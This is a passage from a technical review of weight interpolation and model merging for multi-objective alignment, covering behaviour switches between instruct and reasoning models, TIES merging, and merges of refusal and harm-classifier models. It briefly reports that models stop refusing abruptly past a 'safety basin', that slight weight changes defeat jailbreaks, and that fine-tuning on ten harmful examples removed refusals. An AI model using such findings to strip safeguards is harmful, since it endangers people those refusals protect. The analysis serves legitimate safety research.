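However, the difference in reward is a poor measure of how nonlinear the path is. A small error in the logits can change one early word, after which the two responses may have little in common. Conversely, two models can get the same average reward with different responses. A better test is to run both endpoints and the blended model on the same fixed texts, so that errors cannot build up from one token to the next, and compare the blend's logits with the average of the endpoints' logits at every token. Zhou and colleagues' tests of cross-task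 linearity used a similar comparison for the features inside each layer.

Nonlinearity may only shift the balance between the rewards without making a blend worse, as seems to have happened with helpfulness in Shi and colleagues' three-reward experiment. Before concluding that averaging the weights made the blend worse, one should check whether logit mixing gives the same rewards at some other coefficient.

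A small gap between weight interpolation and logit mixing is also easy to misread, because both methods can be far from the best compromise. On a perfectly linear path they agree exactly, so weight interpolation has the same token-by-token error as logit mixing. In Shi and colleagues' experiment on harmlessness and humour, logit mixing fell short of retraining even though it averages no weights. This error may explain the shortfall, but endpoints that had not fully converged could also explain it.

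One could separate the two kinds of error by improving the mixing and seeing whether the rewards rise. Chan and colleagues found that their approximation of whole-response mixing can perform better when it develops more partial responses in parallel. If better mixing raises the rewards substantially for a pair of aligned endpoints, token-by-token mixing was a poor standard of comparison for that pair.

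Another approach is to change what the endpoints are trained for. Image-generating diffusion models have a similar problem, because the reward applies to the finished image while mixing happens at every denoising step. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) argues that earlier mixing methods, including *DeRaDiff*, drop terms from the equations and so introduce errors that are hard to quantify. Its method defines the training objective separately for each step, which makes the mixing exact if the endpoints reach the optimum.

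## Experiments where behaviour changes abruptly between the endpoints

A model's logits can change smoothly along an interpolation path while its behaviour changes abruptly. This happens when a few early tokens determine the rest of the response. A model that starts with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse, and one that starts a reasoning trace (long working before the answer) may write thousands of tokens it would otherwise skip.

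### From smooth logits to a jump

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure" is −4 in the helpful endpoint and 4 in the harmless one. If this gap changes linearly with λ, it equals 8λ − 4, and softmax gives a refusal probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 8λ)).

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
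| Logit gap | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of refusal | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

About 76 of the 96 percentage points of the rise occur in the middle half of the path. If the gap ran from −20 to 20, the rise from 12 to 88 percent would occur between λ = 0.45 and 0.55. A program that always picks the most probable token would turn either curve into a jump from 0 to 100 percent. The switch can also happen away from the midpoint. For example, a gap that runs from −4 to 12 crosses zero at λ = 0.25.

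This path fails the no-dip test because its refusal rate at λ = 0.25 is 12 percent, compared with 26 percent on the straight line. As in the earlier example with two answers, the dip is not a sign that averaging damaged the model.

The switch would barely change a loss curve. If a 500-token reference response begins with "Sorry", lowering that word's probability from 98 to 2 percent raises the loss on one token by 4, but the average loss per token by only 0.008. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out an abrupt change in behaviour, even on the low-loss linear paths that *Thinking at the Right Size* (Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found between base models and their post-trained versions. In the same paper, some smaller models built from reasoning models by weight arithmetic scored worse mainly because they wrote the markers around their reasoning incorrectly.

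### Between instruct and reasoning models

The best-documented recent case is interpolation between a model that answers directly and one that reasons first. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) blended the released instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, with λ as the thinking model's share. They tested the blends on competition maths (AIME 2025), instruction following (IFEval) and multiple-choice science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They counted a response as explicit reasoning if it contained the marker that ends a reasoning trace.

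Each cell in the last three columns gives the average score, then the average number of tokens per response.

| λ | Explicit reasoning | Maths | Instructions | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6 / 15,097 | 83.5 / 1,174 | 41.3 / 570 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2 / 16,794 | 79.7 / 4,933 | 48.9 / 1,107 |
| 0.4 | 1–4% | 55.8 / 12,448 | 70.2 / 6,492 | 61.3 / 5,634 |
| 0.5 | 60–70% | 62.5 / 11,189 | 68.8 / 2,932 | 64.5 / 7,548 |
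| 0.6 | about 100% | 71.0 / 12,681 | 85.9 / 1,445 | 66.2 / 8,769 |
| 0.8 | about 100% | 80.5 / 17,574 | 86.9 / 1,556 | 66.2 / 8,427 |
| 1 | about 100% | 80.4 / 22,813 | 86.6 / 2,091 | 65.8 / 9,114 |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, responses tend to get longer but almost never contain the marker. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from rare to nearly universal. Above 0.6, they report that responses get longer with little further gain, although the maths score still rose by 9.5 points between 0.6 and 0.8. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B models went through similar stages, but the switch came between 0.5 and 0.8.

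The three scores follow different curves even though they come from the same blends. The science score stays above the straight line between its endpoints throughout. The maths score is below its line up to λ = 0.5 and above it from 0.6. The instruction-following score falls almost 15 points below its worse endpoint, then recovers almost completely as λ changes by 0.1.

Most of the improvement in science came before the switch. At λ = 0.4, the science responses were already ten times as long as the instruct model's, though only 4 percent contained the marker, and the score had risen 20 points out of an eventual 25. The blends had evidently begun to reason at length without using the thinking model's format. The marker rate also misses any response that runs out of tokens before its reasoning ends, so it is an imperfect measure of how much a model reasons.

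An experiment on separate layers is consistent with a logit gap that crosses zero. Wu and colleagues applied the λ = 0.8 blend to only some of the model's 36 layers. The marker appeared in 10.6 percent of maths responses when they blended the middle third, and in 31.2 percent when they blended the last third. When they blended both, it appeared in 100 percent, far more than the sum of the two rates. The first two rates correspond to logit gaps of about −2.1 and −0.8. If the instruct model's gap is −8, blending the middle third raises it by 5.9 and blending the last third raises it by 7.2. Both increases together bring the gap to about 5, which gives a rate above 99 percent. The −8 is an assumption, but the gap must be very negative because the instruct model never produced the marker in 1,920 maths responses.

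### Why harder problems change later

*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two pairs of Qwen3 models and found that accuracy and length rose fastest between λ = 0.6 and 0.7. The paper then sampled that interval in steps of 0.01, with 20 repetitions. For the 30-billion-parameter pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, most of it came between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three competitions, the gain only began around 0.69.

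They compare this with emergent abilities, which appear suddenly as models receive more training and appear later for harder tasks. Steady improvement on each step of a problem can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's chance of getting each step right rises linearly from 90 to 99 percent along the path, and that one wrong step makes the answer wrong. For a 10-step problem, accuracy rises from 35 to 90 percent, with 39 percent of the gain in the first half of the path. For a 50-step problem, it rises from 0.5 to 61 percent, with 9 percent of the gain in the first half. A late, steep rise in accuracy therefore doesn't require a sudden change inside the model.

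For the 4-billion-parameter pair, the two studies together suggest that, as λ increases, the blended model adopts the format before it becomes reliable at hard problems. Wu and colleagues found the marker in nearly every response by λ = 0.6, while Lan and colleagues saw maths accuracy rise fastest above λ = 0.6.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These results are less regular than the smooth, monotone trade-off between accuracy and length that the paper describes. The table compares school maths (GSM8K) with competition maths (AIME 2024).

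| λ | School maths: accuracy / tokens | Marker | Competition maths: accuracy / tokens | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.3 / 1,007 | 0% | 20.0 / 1,470 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 85.5 / 379 | 0% | 23.3 / 3,459 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91.9 / 617 | 71% | 20.0 / 15,330 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 91.2 / 902 | 99% | 36.7 / 18,693 | 50% |
| 1 | 89.6 / 1,886 | 100% | 43.3 / 17,887 | 100% |

On school maths, the midpoint is more accurate than either endpoint and uses a third of the thinking model's tokens. On competition maths, the midpoint uses ten times as many tokens as the model at λ = 0 and is no more accurate. The drop in accuracy from 23.3 to 20.0 could be chance, since the test has only 30 problems with eight attempts each. But the midpoint is also almost 12 points below the straight line between the endpoints, which is harder to explain by chance.

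To address this, Yang and colleagues choose λ separately for each question. On the 4-billion-parameter pair, their best method averaged 91.6 percent over five maths benchmarks, against 89.9 percent for a fixed λ of 0.7 and 88.2 percent for the thinking model. It used about as many tokens as the fixed blend. The modest gain over the fixed blend is consistent with questions having different switching points.

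The fixed blend also beat the thinking model, so accuracy peaked before the end of the path. Lan and colleagues found similar peaks at λ = 0.8 for the smaller pair and 0.7 for the larger one, both with fewer tokens than the thinking model used. They suggest that a blend resembles a checkpoint partway through training from the instruct model to the thinking model, and that the thinking model had trained past the best point for these benchmarks. They acknowledge that the developers did not train the models this way, and they had no such checkpoints to compare with the blends. None of these studies retrained a model for a chosen balance of accuracy and length, so they can't show whether the blends are the best available compromises.

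A smooth change in average length can also hide a switch between short and long responses. If half of a model's responses have 500 tokens and half have 8,000, the average is 4,250, although no response is near that length. This may apply to *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used blends of models as teachers at two sizes, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and found that the average length of their reasoning changed smoothly with λ. Small models trained on the 32-billion-parameter blends' reasoning usually did best with an intermediate blend.

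Saini and Pandey (2026), in *ThinkSwitch*, show that blending can be repeated without ruining the models. They trained the instruct version of Qwen3-4B on the thinking model's answers with the reasoning removed, blended the result back into the thinking model, and repeated the cycle. On 30 competition problems, the instruct model went from 10 correct answers to 20 and the thinking model from 14 to 22. Without the blending, scores collapsed towards zero. They did not compare different values of λ, so the experiment doesn't show at which value behaviour might change abruptly.

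### Does shared ancestry bound the loss?

Yang and colleagues argue that blends of an instruct and a thinking model are safe because both descend from one pretrained checkpoint. According to their proof, such models stay in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, so the straight line between them does too. The loss of any blend therefore exceeds the worse endpoint's loss by at most a small tolerance.

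A connected region need not contain the straight line between two of its points, as the tips of a horseshoe show. The proof deals with this by assuming that the basin is approximately convex, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Its first step also cites as a theorem what Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found experimentally, mostly with image classifiers. The disconnected groups of BERT models described earlier are a counterexample to that supposed theorem.

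The bound also fails for the pair of models that Yang and colleagues used, if "loss" means the share of instructions a model gets wrong. Wu and colleagues' midpoint blend of the two Qwen3-4B models failed 31.2 percent of the time on IFEval, compared with 16.5 percent for the worse endpoint. Even if the bound held, it would be much weaker than the no-dip test.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the two models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. Vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ by 14 percent of their length. Lan and colleagues measured a difference of 7.9 percent for the 4-billion-parameter pair, about 70 times the relative change in the reinforcement learning updates described earlier. When they randomly discarded half of the weight differences and scaled up the rest to compensate, the resulting model lost almost all its ability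 to use language. A short calculation puts its overall cosine similarity to the thinking model at about 0.997, so similarity this high doesn't guarantee that a model works. The success of the straight path therefore depends on its direction as well as its length.

A further theorem in the same appendix shows that the features inside the network change continuously with λ. In experiments, the main direction of change in the features correlated with λ at 0.97. But transformers are continuous functions of their weights, so the theorem would apply equally to two unrelated networks whose midpoint performs at chance. Continuity also allows steep changes. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, models interpolated between the same pair produced the reasoning marker in none of their responses at λ = 0.3, 72 percent at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7.

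### Refusal and the safety basin

The clearest evidence of a sharp threshold in refusal comes from random changes to a model's weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They shifted each model's weights in random directions, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

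Small changes to the weights left refusals intact, and the paper calls this safe region a safety basin. Beyond a certain distance, safety disappeared abruptly, which the paper compares to a step function, while general capability declined gradually. The models still wrote fluent text after they stopped refusing, so a loss of fluency cannot explain the drop.

Peng and colleagues made the models' responses deterministic, so the response to each request switches abruptly between refusal and compliance. The average over 80 requests is also steep, which suggests that many of the responses switch at about the same distance. If they switched at widely different distances, the average would change gradually. However, the researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can produce false positives. The base version of Llama 2 appeared to refuse some requests only because it repeated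 the safety instructions in its prompt.

They also interpolated from the base version of Llama 2 to its chat version in 20 steps. Near the chat model, the blends were as safe as the chat model itself. A user who moves slightly away from an aligned endpoint may therefore see no loss of refusals and wrongly conclude that moving further is safe. However, this path connects a model to its starting checkpoint, and the threshold could be in a quite different place on a path between a helpful and a harmless model.

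A model's robustness to random noise in its weights is a poor guide to its behaviour on a path towards another endpoint. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to every weight, which moves the model a total distance of about 250 across its seven billion weights. By a standard bound for Gaussian noise, this result guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 in every direction only for shifts with a total distance of up to about 0.004. Shifting each weight by 0.00002 already moves the model 1.7, so the result guarantees almost nothing about a path towards another endpoint. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is not random, and earlier work that Peng and colleagues cite removed Llama 2's refusals by fine-tuning it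 on ten harmful examples.

The threshold also depends on the prompt. Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2's safety instructions made all four models safer, including slightly altered versions within the basin. They also found that many jailbreaks, which attackers had designed to overcome a particular model's refusals, stopped working after a slight random change to that model's weights. Safety instructions move a request's logit gap further from the point where the model switches from refusing to complying, while a successful jailbreak may move it only just past that point.

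### Lost at the midpoint or merely switched

When one endpoint refuses a request and the other complies, the behaviour must switch somewhere between them, and the user only needs to know where. If a blend complies with a request that both endpoints refuse, interpolation has lost a behaviour they share, and no choice of λ represents a preference for complying.

Such a loss can occur even when the logits are linear. Suppose the two endpoints refuse in different words, and both give complying the second-highest logit. The logits below are invented.

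| First word | Endpoint 1 | Endpoint 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Unfortunately | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Sure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of refusal | 88% | 88% | 42% |

If both endpoints rank the same word first, averaging their logits keeps it first, because its logit is higher than every other word's in both models and so also in the average. A weight-averaged model can rank a different word first only if its logits differ from the endpoints' average, and the fixed-text test described earlier would detect that difference.

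The dip in instruction following looks like a loss of ability. At λ = 0.4, only 1.6 percent of responses contained the thinking model's marker, so those responses can explain at most 1.6 points of the 13.3-point fall in the score. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to instructions that limit the length of the answer, but this can't be the whole explanation, because responses at λ = 0.5 were shorter than those at 0.2 and scored 11 points lower. The sampling settings don't explain the fall either, since the λ = 0.4 blend scored between 69.7 and 71.3 under 12 combinations of settings.

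But the blend at λ = 0.5 still had the ability, since at least one of eight attempts succeeded for 93 percent of the prompts, compared with 89.5 percent for the instruct model. It had become unreliable, possibly because it mixed the two models' formats. Lan and colleagues saw a similar dip in creative writing scores and, after examining the texts, attributed it mainly to inconsistent formatting rather than worse writing. Inconsistent formatting is still a failure for users whose software expects a fixed format.

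A coarse grid of λ values can miss a drop in score and obscure where behaviour switches. If Wu and colleagues had tested only λ = 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the lowest instruction-following score would have been 79.7 instead of 68.8, and explicit reasoning would have appeared to go from 0 to 100 percent somewhere between λ = 0.2 and 0.6. Lan and colleagues sample coarsely first and then finely around the steepest change, which locates switches better but can still miss a narrow dip elsewhere.

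Averaging the three benchmark scores in Wu and colleagues' experiment hides the dip. The mean rises at every step from λ = 0 to 0.8 (57.1, 60.3, 62.4, 65.3, 74.4, 77.9), even though one of the three abilities fell by 15 points and then recovered.

Averaging over prompts can also make abrupt switches look gradual. If a model switches abruptly from compliance to refusal on each of 100 harmful requests, at values of λ spread evenly between 0 and 1, its refusal rate rises in a straight line. At the midpoint, it refuses 50 requests and answers the other 50 in full, rather than giving cautious, partial answers to all 100.

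## Experiments with conflicting or unequal updates

The abrupt switches between instruct and reasoning models arose from how behaviour depends on logits. A blend can also fail because of how two updates combine in the weights. The updates may cancel each other, averaging may weaken both, or one may be large enough to disrupt the behaviour that the other produced. Experiments often don't separate these causes, although they need different remedies.

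### Cancellation, dilution and unequal size

Take a model with only two weights, both zero in the starting checkpoint. The numbers are invented.

| Cause of loss | Helpful update | Harmless update | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Unrelated updates | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Unequal size | (2, 0) | (0, 10) | (1, 5) |

When two training runs change a weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, averaging returns it to its starting value and undoes both changes. If helpfulness requires a higher weight and harmlessness a lower one, retraining the model for both would involve the same conflict. But training runs can also move a weight in opposite directions by accident, in which case the performance lost by averaging is avoidable.

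When the updates are unrelated, the average keeps half of each. Adding the updates would give (2, 2) and keep both in full, but interpolation cannot produce that model because the interpolation coefficients add up to 1.

Averaging keeps half of each update even when their sizes differ, so unequal sizes do no harm if each reward depends only on its own weight. They do harm if helpfulness also depends slightly on the second weight. Suppose helpfulness falls by the squared distance of the first weight from 2, plus 0.1 times the square of the second weight. The starting checkpoint is then 4 points below the helpful endpoint. The blend is 1.1 points below it with equal updates and 3.5 points below with unequal updates, which leaves only 0.5 of the 4 points gained from helpfulness training.

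The cosine similarity between the two updates is −1 in the first row and 0 in the other two, so it can't distinguish dilution from a difference in size.

### How TIES resolves sign conflicts

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a widely used method for the first two problems. It has three steps:

1. Trim: keep only the largest changes in each update, typically the top 20 percent, and reset the rest to zero.
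2. Elect: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros.

The method then multiplies the result by a scaling factor and adds it to the starting checkpoint. If three models change a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.5, the total is +0.1, so TIES averages only the two positive changes and gets +0.3 before scaling. A plain average of all three would be about +0.03.

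When two models change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change and discards the smaller, which is questionable if the conflict reflects a real trade-off. Suppose the helpful endpoint changes a weight by +0.5 and the harmless one by −0.4, and each reward falls by the squared distance from its own endpoint. A user who weights the rewards equally does best with the average, +0.05. TIES picks +0.5, which loses twice as much combined reward as the average does. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, nevertheless describes TIES as particularly valuable for models aligned to conflicting values, because it preserves the dominant signal in each parameter.

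### What the TIES experiments measured

Yadav and colleagues merged models they had fine-tuned for separate tasks. The T5 language models covered seven tasks, including question answering, and the CLIP image models covered eight classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Separate fine-tuned models | Plain average | TIES | One model trained on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
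| T5-base | 82.8 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 83.6 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 65.8 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 86.0 | 93.5 |

TIES recovered between about a third and three fifths of the accuracy that plain averaging lost, and joint training was still well ahead.

Sign conflicts occurred even between two models and became more common as the number of models rose. But they are weak evidence of opposed goals. Yadav and colleagues found about as much conflict among ten BERT checkpoints fine-tuned for the same task as among models for different tasks. With little trimming, the ten checkpoints had conflicting signs on almost 80 percent of the weights. That is less than the 99.8 percent expected if each of the ten changed every weight in a random direction. For two models, the expected figure would be 50 percent.

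Much of the loss from averaging seems to have come from diluting the updates. When Yadav and colleagues merged models for only two tasks, plain averaging lost about 10 percent of the fine-tuned models' performance, while TIES and task arithmetic lost almost none. Task arithmetic adds the updates and multiplies the sum by a single scaling factor, without resolving sign conflicts. With two models, a factor of 0.5 gives the plain average, so task arithmetic's advantage can only come from using a different factor.

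Removing parts of TIES one at a time supports the same conclusion. On T5-base, the full method scored 74.5. It scored 73.1 without the sign election, 72.6 when the average included the zeros left by trimming, and 72.0 without a tuned scaling factor. The last two changes affect how much averaging shrinks the updates, and they lowered the score more than leaving conflicts unresolved did.

Signs still matter for the largest changes. In another test, Yadav and colleagues used eleven models trained with (IA)³, a method that learns small vectors to rescale a frozen model's activations. Reversing the signs of the largest 20 or 30 percent of the changes made performance collapse, while reversing the rest had little effect. They then replaced the elected signs with those of a model trained on all eleven tasks, and the merged model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's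 73.1. But getting those signs required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid. Signs from a smaller joint run, with 32 examples per task, raised the score to only 67.7 at best.

A model can get better at classifying satellite images without getting worse at reading traffic signs, so most of the loss was avoidable in principle. Opposed rewards are a harder case because improving one can make the other worse.

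### Opposed rewards in rewarded soups

The two weak results in *Rewarded soups* described earlier, with METEOR in captioning and with the unsafe-image detector in image generation, both involved conflicting rewards. In captioning, Rame and colleagues judged how similar two metrics were by whether training on one improved the other. For BLEU4 and ROUGE, the most similar of the pairs they discuss, the blends clearly beat the retrained models. For BLEU1 and ROUGE, which were less similar, the two methods were about equal. For BLEU1 and METEOR, the least similar of the three, retraining did better.

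The unsafe-image detector compares each image with a list of unsafe words. It flags low-quality images less often, so a model can raise its safety score by making worse images. This conflict between safety and quality comes partly from a flaw in the detector, since people who want safe images don't usually want low-quality ones.

Rame and colleagues acknowledge that interpolation is likely to do less well when rewards are fully antagonistic. They suggest two explanations, different curvatures and endpoints that are too far apart, but measured neither. The first fits these cases better because the blends fell behind retraining without collapsing, as the quadratic theory predicts when curvatures differ.

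Dilution could also have contributed to the image result, because an equal average of three models keeps only a third of each update. But diluted updates can still improve a model. In captioning, Rame and colleagues took an equal average of five networks: the starting checkpoint, which had been trained on CIDEr, and four networks trained on other metrics. The average scored better than the starting checkpoint on every metric except CIDEr.

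### A harm classifier merged with a refusal model

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, studied two safety goals that sound compatible. They used supervised fine-tuning, with the same settings, to train two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. One was trained to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, using the CARES dataset, and the other to refuse jailbreak attempts, using WildJailbreak. The researchers then merged the two models in equal shares, using four methods.

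| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All the merged models retained the refusal behavior, but none retained the classification ability. SLERP is meant to interpolate along an arc, but these two sets of weights were so similar that the software used the plain average instead, so the experiment compared three methods rather than four. DARE-TIES discards changes at random, scales up the rest and then elects a sign for each parameter. Both methods that elect signs did worse on classification than the plain average, contrary to what the survey's advice would suggest.

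The two updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not cancel overall. But the refusal update was four to five times as long in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that this difference in size caused the collapse, and note that the refusal model had about 29 times as much training data. The mechanism is clear for TIES, which resolved 73.5 percent of the sign conflicts in favour of the refusal model. Choudhary and colleagues also say that trimming favours the larger update, but trimming as Yadav and colleagues define it keeps the same share of every update, whatever its size.

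The size of the updates is a less obvious explanation for the plain average's result, since the average keeps half of each update. A conflict in outputs may matter more. The classifier refused almost nothing, presumably because it answered most prompts with a harm level. The two models therefore start their responses to a harmful prompt differently, even though their updates are nearly orthogonal. If the refusal update shifts the logits further, the averaged model refuses.

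The scores fit this account. If scores changed linearly between the endpoints, the plain average would score 38.9 percent on classification and 44.4 percent on refusal. It scores far lower on classification and far higher on refusal, as one would expect if the behaviour switches well before λ = 0.5, where λ is the refusal model's share. Choudhary and colleagues tested only λ = 0.5, so a smaller share of the refusal model might have preserved more of both behaviours.

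It is also unclear whether the merged models lost the ability to recognize harm. Every merge scored far below the 25 percent expected from picking one of the four levels at random. The starting checkpoint scored 0.3 percent, which suggests that it rarely answered in the required format. The merged models may have lost the format too. Checking how often they gave a valid harm level would help settle this.

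Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that each model needs. After plain averaging, 43 percent of the heads needed only by the classifier were still necessary, compared with 82 percent of those needed only by the refusal model. After SLERP, the figures were 67 and 71 percent. SLERP and plain averaging had produced essentially the same model, so much of the difference between their figures must be noise in the search. The head counts are therefore weak evidence about what merging destroys.

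### The run with matched data

To test whether the amount of data explained the collapse, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, as many as the classifier had, and repeated the merges.

| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model, matched data | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Plain average | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
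| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Shrinking the large refusal update made classification slightly worse with the plain average and TIES, which suggests that the update's size was not the only problem. Classification improved only with DARE-TIES, but it was still below random guessing, and the merged model lost most of its refusals.

Choudhary and colleagues think the run supports size as the immediate cause, mainly because of the DARE-TIES result. They acknowledge that the new refusal model was also weaker on its own, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They report that the share of changes larger than 0.002 fell about fortyfold, but they don't give the new length of the whole update, so some of the original difference in length may have remained.

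Dilution could explain the low classification scores in both runs. An even average halves the classifier's update, which may leave too little of it to produce harm levels reliably. Averaging the classifier with the starting checkpoint would test this. If that blend also scored about 10 percent, the refusal model would have contributed little to the drop in scores. As a complementary test, Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the original updates to the same length before merging.

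*DisTaC* (2025) gives cleaner evidence that an update's size can matter, because it kept the tasks and data the same. It fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers for eight tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other, and the higher rate made the updates five to seven times as long. Including a single long update among the others made every merging method worse, by up to 14 percent. The higher learning rate may also have changed the updates in other ways.

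The Gemma experiment covers one small model and one pair of goals, and neither endpoint came from RLHF. Endpoints trained on preferences for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are closer to those usually interpolated.

### Helpful, honest and harmless models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, used DPO to train five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Three versions each specialized in one of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the other two combined helpfulness with either honesty or harmlessness. They merged the five versions of each model and compared the results with single models trained on all the data mixed together, which is the DPO counterpart of multi-objective retraining.

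They conclude that helpfulness training benefits all three qualities, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. Their scores only partly support this. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0, but lowered Llama's by only 0.2 points. Helpfulness training also lowered Mistral's honesty score by 1.6 points.

The harmlessness score averages two benchmarks, one that tests safety and one that tests whether a model answers innocuous prompts that merely look risky. Honesty training made both models more cautious. Their safety scores rose, but they also refused more of the innocuous prompts.

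The next table shows the average relative improvement over the starting checkpoint across the three qualities. "Rewarded soup" is a weighted average of the five models.

| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +7.4% | 0.0% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.6% | −0.2% |
| TIES | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Simple data mixture | +3.9% | +0.2% |
| Best data mixture | +10.2% | +1.5% |

Yang and colleagues argue that linear averaging is limited because it ignores conflicts between parameters. On Llama, however, linear averaging did far better than TIES, and the rewarded soup nearly matched the best data mixture. On Mistral, TIES did slightly better than either average. Their method, which works on the main components of each update, beat all of these on both models.

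The plain averages also nearly passed the no-dip test. Of the six scores (three qualities for each of two models), five were above the mean of the five endpoints and the sixth was 0.5 points below it. The conflict between honesty and harmlessness therefore did not cause a collapse like the one in the Gemma experiment. However, each method has only one result per model, so the comparison does not show how the scores change with the coefficients.

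The large gains on Llama come mostly from fewer needless refusals. The rewarded soup raised the score for answering innocuous prompts from 27.0 to 50.1, while its safety score fell from 91.2 to 90.9. Harmlessness contributed about two thirds of the average improvement, but a user who cares mainly about blocking dangerous requests gained little from this merge.

### Does distance between objectives predict the loss?

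Yang and colleagues' main results don't relate the merged models' scores to the distance between the updates, and their two models allow only a rough comparison. Honesty and harmlessness conflicted more on Mistral, where the rewarded soup was 1.7 points behind the best data mixture, compared with 0.6 on the other model. But joint training also achieved much less on Mistral, which suggests that the model had less room to improve.

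The captioning results are better evidence that distance matters, since blending did worse relative to retraining as the metrics became less similar. However, the results cover only three pairs of metrics, and the similarity was in behaviour rather than in weights.

Researchers disagree about what similarity between weight updates implies for merging. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a cosine near zero as a good sign. It cites an experiment in which making the updates more similar, while keeping each model's own performance fixed, caused the merged model to collapse. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) found that merging helped more when updates were well aligned than when they were not. Its method builds on model soups, which average several runs with the same objective. A direction shared by such runs is likely to be useful signal,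 but one shared by updates for different tasks may mean that the tasks compete for the same weights.

Opposite updates seem more clearly harmful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) merged models trained to make their written reasoning reflect how they reach answers. Two objectives produced moderately similar updates and reinforced each other. A third tended to cancel the gains, and its update pointed almost the opposite way along the main axis of a principal component analysis. But this analysis usually subtracts the average update first, which can make even unrelated updates appear opposed.

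Scoring each endpoint on the other's goal is a simpler check, and in the Gemma experiment it revealed a conflict that the cosine did not. Training the classifier had cut refusals of attacks from 28.7 to 0.8 percent even before merging.

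## Experiments that try to repair a failed interpolation

In the Gemma merges, size, dilution and conflicting outputs could each explain the loss of the classifier's ability. Changing one of these conditions and merging again can show which mattered. If the ability comes back, that condition was probably limiting the merge. However, many published repairs change several conditions at once.

Some repairs only choose a better λ, which selects another point on the same straight line. This requires evaluations on held-out prompts but no training, and it can fix a failure of the λ = µ test. It can't remove a dip or produce a compromise that isn't on the line. Doing either requires changing the endpoints or letting the blend leave the line.

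### Equalizing the lengths of the updates

Choudhary and colleagues suggested rescaling the classifier's update and the refusal model's update to the same length. On its own, this mostly amounts to choosing a different λ. Suppose the refusal update is five times as long, and we shrink it to a fifth before taking an even average. The result keeps half of the classifier's update and a tenth of the refusal update. Interpolating between the original endpoints at λ = 1/6 and then scaling the update to 60 percent gives the same model.

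*DisTaC* also changes the endpoint. It shrinks the long update to the average length of the others, which may weaken the model. It then trains the shrunken model for 500 steps to reproduce the original model's predictions on unlabelled data, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their shrunken values. The table gives average accuracy on the eight image tasks when one of the eight updates was five to seven times too long.

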